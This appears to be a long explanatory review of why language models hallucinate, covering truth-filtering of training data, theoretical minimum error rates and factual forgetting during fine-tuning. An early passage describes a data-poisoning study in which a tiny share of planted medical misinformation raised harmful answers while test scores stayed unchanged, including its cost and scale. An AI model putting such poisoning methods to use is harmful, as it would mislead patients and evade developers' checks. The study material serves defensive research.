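Developers mostly clean training data by filtering it for quality. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes filters that rate pages for quality, educational level and density of knowledge. The English web text they selected was five times larger than FineWeb-Edu, a well-known filtered collection, and models trained on it did better on tests of knowledge. Educational pages are probably more accurate than the average page, but a well-written page can still be wrong. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes another filtering system, acknowledges that the system does not check facts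 and may retain misinformation.

Much of the evidence on whether false text matters comes from experiments that add errors to training data instead of removing them. These suggest that some kinds of error do more harm than others. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would split its probability equally between the two. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave 59% to the correct solutions, although smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the correct ones got only 44–49% at every model size. One false rule of a different design was an exception, for unclear reasons.

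These models are tiny, and mathematics is an unusual subject because correct solutions follow rules. If the pattern holds more widely, scattered errors matter less than errors that many pages repeat in the same form, such as popular misconceptions and propaganda. A filter should then target the repeated errors, but they are hard to spot because their wording is familiar.

Deliberately planted text can be consistent in the same way. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular open training collection. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the models more likely to spread medical errors. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful responses increased by 4.8% while scores on standard tests stayed the same,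 so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the harm.

In a training run of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is one million tokens. The fake articles that Alber and colleagues generated averaged 600 tokens, so fewer than 2,000 would make up that share, and the team produced 50,000 for less than $100. Their models had only 1.3 or 4 billion weights, and an increase of 4.8% is modest. But the experiment implies that cleaning has to be very thorough. If 0.1% of a collection were medical misinformation, a filter that caught 99% of it would still leave 0.001%.

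In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) came closer to testing cleaning itself. They trained one version of a model on misleading Facebook posts, another on corrected versions of the same posts and a third on neutral text. The misleading posts, from January 2020, said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. The researchers then asked each version for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the version trained on misleading posts, 3 of 36 from the one trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 from the one trained on neutral text.

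Correcting the posts therefore removed most of the damage, at least when 100 passages made up nearly 2% of the training text, a far higher concentration than a rumour would have on the web. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the three runs on misleading posts produced the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers.

The study also shows why a filter that checks figures would not be enough. When Tian and Rizoiu put the correct figure of 24 into the misleading wording about arrests, models still claimed there had been arson arrests.

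In a separate experiment, researchers trained models on false statements about capital cities and then on true ones. The models again gave the right capital when asked directly, but the correction did not fix their choices in a guessing game that depended on the same facts. Removing a falsehood before training may therefore work better than correcting the model later.

### Correcting fine-tuning data

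Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining collections, so checking each example is more practical. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes one method, which removes the incorrect claims from each document and merges the rest into a new training text.

The preference data used for DPO can contain a different kind of error, where the preferred answer in a pair is the less accurate one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) checked both answers in each pair and swapped the labels when the preferred answer was less factual. It also gave more weight to pairs with a clear difference in accuracy and added answers with deliberate hallucinations as examples of what to avoid.

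With these changes, the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B, an open model, fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. Another model improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on one version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. These gains are large for such a simple method, but it combines corrected labels with two other changes, so the gains can't all be attributed to the cleaning. A lower hallucination rate also does not show whether the model still gives as much correct information.

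### What a truth filter would cost

Checking a pretraining collection is a much bigger job. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an open model trained on 17.5 trillion tokens in its main stage, describes how the company looked for pages rich in useful facts, without necessarily checking whether those facts were true. Running its best classifier, a model with 8 billion weights, over the whole collection would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Yandex first used filters that needed less compute, so that the large classifier had to process only about 5% of the text. Fact-checking would presumably take far more compute per page, because a page can contain dozens of claims and each may need a search.

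Having a language model judge each passage from memory would be cheaper, but models can confuse what is true with what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then tested them on misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. As pretraining went on, the models switched back and forth between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true. A filter built on a model that was judging by how claims sounded would delete the fact about Mercury and keep the misconceptions. Finished models are better judges than half-trained ones, but even Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions on AA-Omniscience wrongly.

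A fairly accurate filter can also do more harm than good when falsehoods are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of false passages and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. If one passage in 20 is false, the filter removes about five false passages for every true one. If one in 100,000 is false, as in the medical experiment, it removes about a thousand true passages for every false one.

Existing filters discard a lot of useful text. Yandex searched the web for pages that helped to answer its test questions, confirmed that training on such pages improved the scores, and checked whether its collection contained them. It had never collected 41% of the pages, and its filters had discarded another 24%, which left 35% in the final training data. The filters had therefore discarded about two in five of the useful pages that reached them. A developer who tightens a filter to remove falsehoods risks losing more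 pages like these, including the only copies of some rare facts.

After Yandex made its filters less likely to reject factual pages and added rewritten versions of many of them, the model's score on a hard factual test rose by about 5 percentage points. This improvement in accuracy does not show whether the model also guessed less when it did not know the answer.

### True text that still leads to errors

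A statement can be true when somebody writes it and false by the time a model repeats it. Alber and colleagues sorted the parts of The Pile by how easily an attacker could plant misinformation in them, and classed Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, as safe. Nobody can tamper with a book printed before 1919, but they noted that its medical advice may be out of date. To remove outdated statements, a filter would need data on whether and when each statement was true. Yandex identified repealed provisions when it collected Russian legal codes, which is feasible because laws have a formal status. For facts that change quickly, it relies on search instead of the model's memory.

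Accurate examples can also teach a model to make errors. Yandex added automatically written questions and answers to its pretraining data, including many about people's ages. The answers about dead people always gave the dates of birth and death as well as the age. The trained model could answer such questions correctly, but if the prompt first mentioned that Pushkin was born in 1799, it gave Lermontov's age as 1814, the year of his birth. Fact-checking the training examples would not have caught the problem. It went away, at least on the questions the company tried, after Yandex rewrote the examples with more varied wording and contexts.

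Finally, a model may be trained on a true statement and still fail to learn it. When Yandex added its factual pages to a much larger collection, longer training runs did not bring the expected gains on factual tests, and some produced lower scores than shorter runs. The company's explanation is that each useful fact made up a smaller share of the training data. *PretrainRL* (2026) likewise attributes factual hallucination mainly to the uneven frequency of facts in pretraining text rather than to noisy or polluted data.

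## Why error-free training data still leaves errors

Removing every false statement from the training data would not stop a base model from making things up. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for text that a model writes without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to questions and abstentions in the *Nature* article that also reports the scoring experiment. Both proofs assume that every training example is true, and both give a minimum error rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data.

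Some models never state falsehoods, such as one that always answers "I don't know" or one that recites error-free training documents word for word. But both are poor at predicting new text, which is what pretraining rewards. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this conflict between accuracy and prediction with a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor has to give such sentences a fair probability, because people often write them. When the same model generates text, it will produce similar sentences with its own combinations of person, food and place, and nearly all of them will be false.

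### Sorting statements and generating them

Kalai and colleagues derive the minimum by comparing two tasks: generating statements, and sorting statements that somebody else supplies into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting. It computes the probability of each statement and accepts those above a cut-off. The theorem links the errors in the two tasks, using these terms:

- V is the set of valid statements, including abstentions, and E is the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
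- The *error rate* is the probability that the model generates a statement from E.
- The *sorting error* is the share of mistakes on a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are random picks from E. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) is the calibration error: the difference between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output above it.

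For any model and any error-free training distribution,

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. One kind is a false statement above the cut-off. Each such statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the sorting error.

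The other kind of mistake is a valid statement below the cut-off. Suppose a share P of the training text falls there. That text makes up P/2 of the sorting test, and the model rejects all of it, so it adds P to the doubled sorting error. By the definition of δ, at least P − δ of the model's own output also falls below the cut-off. At most |V|/|E| of the model's output can be both valid and below the cut-off, because there are at most |V| such statements and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the cut-off, at least P − δ − |V|/|E|, is false. Adding the two cases gives the formula.

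For example, suppose the training data omits the birthdays of 1,000 people, and a model spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 possible statements of their birthdays. Each statement gets 1/365,000, just under the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the model rejects them all, including the true statements that make up half of the test. Its sorting error is 50% and δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 99.73%, which matches the actual rate of 364 in 365 to two decimal places.

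The minimum is only informative if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the pretraining loss when one scales all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down together. If δ were large, this rescaling could lower the loss. The Apple team argues that pretraining leaves few such easy improvements, so δ should be small.

### Facts that appear once

The size of the sorting error depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and colleagues analyze *arbitrary facts*, where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all other questions. Birthdays are close to this, because knowing a thousand of them does not help you guess another.

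For such facts, the model's errors depend on how much the training data leave out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the missing share from a sample. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The equivalent figure for training data is the *singleton rate*, which is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples.

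The theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% over the random choice of facts and training examples:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 stands for the two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance in the sample. The supplement by Kalai and colleagues also proves that the minimum could not be much higher, by describing a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most

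singleton rate − singleton rate/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N.

The table applies both formulas to birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%.

| Training examples (N) | Every model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no information (below zero) | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% − δ | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% − δ | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% − δ | 20.0% |

With 10,000 examples, the allowance for chance is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate above zero. The minimum rises above zero at roughly 330,000 examples. With 100 million examples, a model with no calibration error must err on at least 18.0% of its responses, and the best calibrated model errs on no more than 20.1%.

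The proof combines Turing's estimate with the sorting formula. If a question never appeared in the training data, its correct answer had no influence on the model, so the answer might as well have been drawn at random after training. No model can then sort the right answer from the wrong ones better than a coin toss. The sorting error on these questions is therefore half their share of the total, and the formula doubles it to give the whole share.

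Kalai and colleagues explain that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That error rate is a share of the model's responses, not of distinct facts. It assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data, so one famous person can count thousands of times. The errors also don't have to be about the people who appear once. The calibrated model in the supplement memorises all of those birthdays and answers correctly, but it errs on people who never appear. The number of people who appear once only indicates how many never appear.

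The 20% is also an illustration, and the singleton rate of real training data could be very different. Kalai and Vempala expect many singletons in obscure material such as notes from public meetings.

### Why adding "I don't know" is not enough

The theorem still applies if the training text includes abstentions, which are an obvious remedy. Under its assumptions, "I don't know" is a valid response, and the data may contain any number of such responses.

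Pretraining on such data teaches a model how often people abstain on a kind of question, but not when the model itself should abstain. If 30% of the training responses to questions about birthdays are "I don't know", the calibrated model in the supplement abstains on 30% of the birthdays it has never seen and guesses the other 70%. Adding more abstentions lowers the singleton rate, because they count towards N, and so reduces errors. But the model makes fewer errors because it declines more often, not because it judges better which answers to withhold.

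Text reflects what its writer knew, not what the model has learned. The author of an obituary knows the date of birth and states it. A forum user who writes "no idea" may be talking about a date that appeared a hundred times in the model's training data. To learn when to abstain, a model needs examples or rewards that depend on what it has learned, and even an error-free collection of general text cannot supply these.

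### Errors that nothing in the statistics requires

If every fact of some kind appears many times in the training data, the singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate. The capitals of countries are facts of this kind, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule. They see none for summaries that contradict their source either, since a program could compare the two and discard the summary.

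Invented references to books and articles were among the best-known hallucinations of early chatbots. These errors are more surprising because authors publicise their work, so most titles appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggested that the models lacked the capacity to store so many titles, and that changes to the models or their training might solve the problem. The Stanford retest of older findings supports their suggestion, since two of the newest models rarely invented a citation.

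Kalai and colleagues attribute errors like these to a poor model. An extreme example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model makes the same prediction for both. If the two prompts are equally common and the only options are "her mind" and "his mind", the model must be wrong at least half the time, even with unlimited perfect data.

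Modern models have similar weaknesses. They read text in tokens that usually span several letters, which makes it hard to count letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D, so better data was not the natural remedy for this error.

A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a model can also fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. Such failures may account for many of the errors that large models still make.

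### What later training can change

The theorem sets a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models, but developers do not have to release a calibrated model. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 preprint states that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models" and gives the example of a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

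The formula shows how such a system avoids the minimum. Suppose 70% of the training responses to some set of questions are answers and 30% are abstentions, and further training teaches the model to abstain every time. Its error rate falls to zero. The share of abstentions has risen from 30% in the training text to 100% in the model's output, so δ is 70 percentage points, and subtracting it removes the minimum.

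δ measures only whether the model's output has the same mix as the training text. A model could keep accurate estimates of how likely its answers are to be right and use them to decide when to abstain. Its δ would be large, but it would be honest without losing reliable confidence estimates.

Later training often damages calibration. In OpenAI's own multiple-choice tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so after it. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations. A model must lose calibration to go below the minimum error rate for calibrated models, but losing it does not guarantee fewer errors, because a model can also lose calibration by becoming overconfident.

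Some of the assumptions are also unrealistic. The theorem assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training data, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that facts are independent. Kalai and colleagues argue that violating the first two would probably make errors more common. Violating the third could make them less common. For example, if people in the data eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly guess their lunch on a day missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala concede that the messiness of real text might lower the minimum error rate.

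### Stronger claims of impossibility

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that the correct answers to a set of questions can be defined so that every model a computer can run, calibrated or not, makes errors. They assume that each question has exactly one correct answer and that some computer program could produce all the correct answers. They list every model in every state of training, and every possible question. They then define the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. In a variant of the proof, each correct answer differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong infinitely often.

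The weakness of Xu and colleagues' proof is that it defines the correct answers in terms of the models' answers. It shows that every model errs in some possible world, but users care about the actual one. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real world, but this doesn't show that people ask the questions the proof constructs.

A model that fails on one question in a billion will fail infinitely often if the list of questions never ends, so "infinitely often" does not imply a high error rate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That does not follow, because hallucinations can be inevitable and still rare, a distinction made in the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

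Xu and colleagues make a stronger case about specific tasks that need more computation than a model performs. For example, the number of steps needed to list every n-letter string from a two-letter alphabet doubles with each additional letter, while the computing time of current models grows much more slowly. No amount of training data would let these models complete the list as n grows, but a model could still say that the list is too long to write.

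Abstention largely answers this impossibility claim, as Xu and colleagues concede. Although their formal definition counts "I don't know" as an error, they accept in their discussion that a model that never answers does not hallucinate, and that a model may decline any number of questions. They can construct a world in which a model's answer is wrong only if the question comes from outside its training data. They also state that the theorem does not apply to models that consult a database or other outside knowledge.

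Other results concern a conflict between avoiding errors and being able to say everything that is true. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a learner that sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. The learner knows only that the language is on some list of candidates, which may be infinite. They proved that the learner can always eventually stop making errors, but their method does this by producing an ever narrower range of strings.

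Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that some such loss is unavoidable for most interesting lists of candidates. In their terms, a learner is *consistent* if, given enough data, it produces only valid new strings, and it has *breadth* if it can eventually produce all of them. No learner that writes one token at a time can have both, unless the examples would eventually allow it to identify the language.

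Suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all but one, and 7 has not appeared in a million training examples. The learner may be making an error if it is willing to output 7, and may be leaving out a valid string if it isn't. It can avoid errors in the long run by outputting only numbers larger than any it has seen, but then it never covers the smaller ones missing from its training data.

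Abstention is a way around this result too, because a learner that declines to say 7 gives up some breadth, which the theorem allows. Kalavasis and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that only outputs "I am a language model". Few users need a chatbot that could produce every true statement, so the theorem leaves room for a useful system with no errors, but it does not show how much such a system would have to leave out. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) explores the opposite compromise, in which a learner tolerates a small rate of errors in return for more breadth.

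Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that a learner can achieve both consistency and breadth if it sees invalid strings labelled as invalid. In the example, the learner only needs to be told that 7 is wrong. A filter that deletes falsehoods leaves only valid examples, which is the setting where the conflict arises. A dataset that keeps some falsehoods and labels them as false contains more information. The proof concerns a setting far simpler than real language, but it fits Filippova's experiment, in which tagging noisy examples worked better than deleting most of them.

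### Repeating facts and removing duplicates

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that choose each item in a sequence from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose, which lowers the theoretical minimum hallucination rate and is consistent with a slope below one.

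The researchers then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and tried to reduce hallucination without changing the singleton rate. They picked 5% of the training examples at random and repeated each one ten times in the last third of training. For T5-small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

The effect of repeating examples depended on when they were repeated and on the model's design. In the two T5 models, late repetition reduced hallucination, while early repetition did not change the final rate. In the two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, and late repetition increased it. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the four models. Today's chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2, so the smaller reduction seen in the GPT-2 models is more relevant to them.

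Miao and Kearns explain the effect as deliberate overconfidence. The model assigns very high probability to the repeated facts and produces them more often, so less of its output consists of things it has barely learned. They warn that the model might bring up those facts too often, like "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

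The 40% figure comes from biographies that the models wrote without being asked about anyone in particular, and a model can improve on that measure by writing more about the people it knows best. The researchers also asked for specific details, such as a named person's birthday. Accuracy on these questions stayed about the same after the repetition, while under ordinary training it continued to improve slightly. Someone who asks about a particular person may therefore gain little. In the terms of Kalavasis and colleagues, the model has gained consistency by losing breadth.

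The study is useful evidence that the singleton rate and calibration affect hallucination as the theory predicts, at least in small models and artificial data. It appeared in a journal in February 2026, and its reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, whose theory it supports.

Copying the whole training collection so that no fact appears only once would bring the singleton count to zero, but it would not add any of the missing facts. The theorem would also stop applying, because it assumes that examples are independent draws, and copies are not. Miao and Kearns saw the practical equivalent in their simple models. The benefit of repetition disappeared as they extended it to more of the training data, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged.

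Developers usually remove duplicates before pretraining, mainly to keep models from memorising particular passages at the expense of general patterns. Miao and Kearns argue that their results challenge doing this everywhere. Their models learned faster and more accurately when more of the facts appeared several times, and Yandex's results with rewritten pages are consistent with this. The case for keeping some repetition is reasonable, but it rests on how networks learn rather than on the theorem, in which a model with perfect memory needs to see a fact only once.

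A sensible policy would distinguish copies of a page from separate accounts of the same fact. Deleting the fortieth copy of a press release probably does no harm. Merging three independent reports of a minor event into one leaves the model with a single chance to learn about it. A truth filter has the same effect if it discards two of the three reports for errors elsewhere on the page. Miao and Kearns suspect that repeating examples that appear only once would work better than repeating examples at random, but they have not tested this.

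## How supervised fine-tuning can add errors

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on facts that the base model never learned can make the model worse at answering questions it used to get right, even if every example is true.

### Learning unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" Before fine-tuning, they tested which questions the base model could already answer. They asked each question ten times, each time after a different set of four solved examples, and recorded the model's top answer plus 16 answers sampled at random from its probabilities. This produced 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total.

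| Group | How the base model answered | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right all ten times | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer right some of the time | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but some sampled answers were | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer ever right | 36% |

For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, the model sometimes answered Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan, so the question counted as maybe known. The sorting seems to work well, since no version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning.

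The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and deleting them changed little. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, but its accuracy on new questions had fallen, most sharply when the training set contained many unknown facts.

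A simple formula fits these results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U.

K is the number of known examples that the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. If it also learns the unknown half, its score should fall to about 36.4%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the training set. For example, a model that learned the locations of unfamiliar places became worse at saying who founded a company.

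Much of the loss was in facts the model had known well. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

Stopping training early is the easiest remedy, but it works less well when a developer trains on many tasks and performance peaks at different times on different tasks. Developers can also drop the unknown examples or replace their answers with "I don't know". When half the facts in a training set were unknown, replacing their answers raised the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of all questions. For every 100 questions, it gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones.

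Training only on the facts the model knew best also gave lower accuracy on the full test (40.5%) than training on the maybe-known facts (43.6%).

### Factual forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, called the effect *factual forgetting*, meaning that the model loses the ability to answer a question it answered correctly before fine-tuning. They worked mainly with Qwen 2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. The training set had 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. They tested the model on other highly known facts that they had kept out of training.

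In the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned to give answers in the expected form, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts fell to 78%. The decline stopped once the model had learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training set, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning on questions and answers reduced accuracy on the held-out facts only when it also taught the model unknown ones.

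Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly, dropping from about 64% to 43% on maybe-known questions. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, lost somewhat less accuracy on highly known facts and finished 11–12 points below the same models trained only on known facts.

Training only on highly known facts also lowered accuracy on weakly known questions from around 16% to 4 or 5%, while training on the mixed set left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts makes weakly known ones harder to retrieve. Like the earlier result on maybe-known facts, this is a reason not to filter a training set down to the facts that are easiest for the model.

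### Three explanations

The first explanation is that imitation teaches guessing. Leo Gao made an early version of this argument in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum. Suppose the person who writes the example answers knows an obscure chemist's birthday and the model does not. Training then rewards the model for guessing a date. After enough such examples, the model may answer every question whether or not it knows the answer. If the writer instead answers "I don't know" to a question the model could answer, training can teach the model to withhold what it knows.

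John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2023. According to The Decoder, he compared a trained network to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. That function could be "answer if the fact is there" or "always answer". Examples written without checking what the model knows can't teach it to answer only when it has the fact.

The second explanation is that the model runs out of storage, so every new fact has to displace an old one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this with later work to give a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

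The third explanation is interference. If a model stores similar subjects in similar ways, changing its weights to record a fact about one could alter its output about the others.

### A million invented places

To compare the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers fine-tuned the model on between a thousand and a million of these facts, and it learned all of them in every run.

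Fine-tuning a model on a million facts about places with name-like labels lowered its accuracy on real, held-out places by 39 points. When the labels were random identifiers, accuracy fell by only 0 to 4 points, regardless of how many facts the model learned.

Lack of storage does not explain this difference. By a simplified version of Allen-Zhu and Li's formula, N facts need about

N × log₂(possible names / N) + N × log₂(possible answers)

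bits. There are about 4.3 billion possible identifiers of this form. With roughly 200 countries to choose from, each fact needs about 20 bits, so a million need 20 million. At 2 bits per weight, the model can hold 3 billion. The new facts would take up less than 1% of its capacity, and even a model that was already full should not lose 39 points to make room for that much.

The habit of guessing does not easily explain it either. Examples about both kinds of place trained the model equally often to state something it had no basis for, so both should have done similar harm.

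The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

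| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rose with similarity and depended much less on the answers. When the researchers also replaced the real countries with invented ones or random labels, the loss was still 38–41 points with a million name-like places and about 4 points with a million identifiers.

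This is good evidence for interference and against a simple shortage of storage, but it is weaker evidence against learned guessing. A model could learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name and treat "Loc_" as the sign of a separate task. The harm would then also rise with similarity. The test also covers only facts that the model had already learned, whereas Gao's argument is mostly about facts that it had not. A model could still recall all the old facts and yet learn to make up answers about everything else.

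### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model as an *associative memory*, which links each subject to an answer. A list of numbers k, called a key, represents each subject, and another list u represents each answer. The memory is a single table of numbers,

W = Σ u(answer to x) k(x)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all stored subjects x. The score of answer y for subject x is

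s(y, x) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x),

and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. One training step changes W by

ΔW = η (u(Greece) − ū) k(Bergadena)ᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ū is the average of all the answers, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The step raises the score of Greece for Bergadena, as intended. But it also changes the score of every answer y for Milan, by

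η ⟨u(y), u(Greece) − ū⟩ × ⟨k(Bergadena), k(Milan)⟩.

The angle brackets measure how much two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The first bracket is the strength of the push towards or away from answer y, and the second is the share of that push that reaches Milan. Milan and Bergadena have similar keys, so training the model to place Bergadena in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. If that score overtakes Italy's, the model no longer places Milan in Italy. The push is just as strong when the model is trained to place Loc_fcfb46ee in Greece, but hardly any of it reaches Milan.

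Thousands of new facts push Milan towards many different countries, and the pushes partly cancel. What remains depends on S, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and each new key. The researchers estimate that

probability of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) ),

where m is the lead of the right answer over the runner-up, d is the length of the keys, and g is a function that falls as its input rises. Forgetting therefore becomes more likely with more new facts, more overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely when the model was surer of the old answer. This last prediction fits the heavier losses among maybe-known facts.

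The derivation makes some unrealistic assumptions, for instance that keys stay fixed during training and that no two new facts have the same answer. Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

Even some of those predictions fail if the similarities in the table are used as the overlaps in the formula. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places give at most 10,000, because no squared similarity can exceed 1. The identifiers should then have caused more forgetting, but they led to a drop of about 4 points, compared with about 10 for the name-like places. This is probably because all representations in a language model have a lot in common, which inflates the measured similarities. The formula plausibly explains why similar names interfere, but developers can't yet use it to calculate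 how much damage a dataset will do.

### Training only some of the layers

Language models of this type alternate between two kinds of layer. *Attention layers* move information between words, while *feed-forward layers* process each word's representation separately and appear to hold much of the factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tried freezing one kind and training the other. They also tried several standard ways to limit how much fine-tuning changes the weights. Every row of the table except the last shows results from the mixed training set.

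| Method | New facts learned | Held-out facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Train feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Train attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Weight decay (pull weights towards zero) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Pull weights towards an earlier copy | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protect important weights) | 94.8% | 82.6% |
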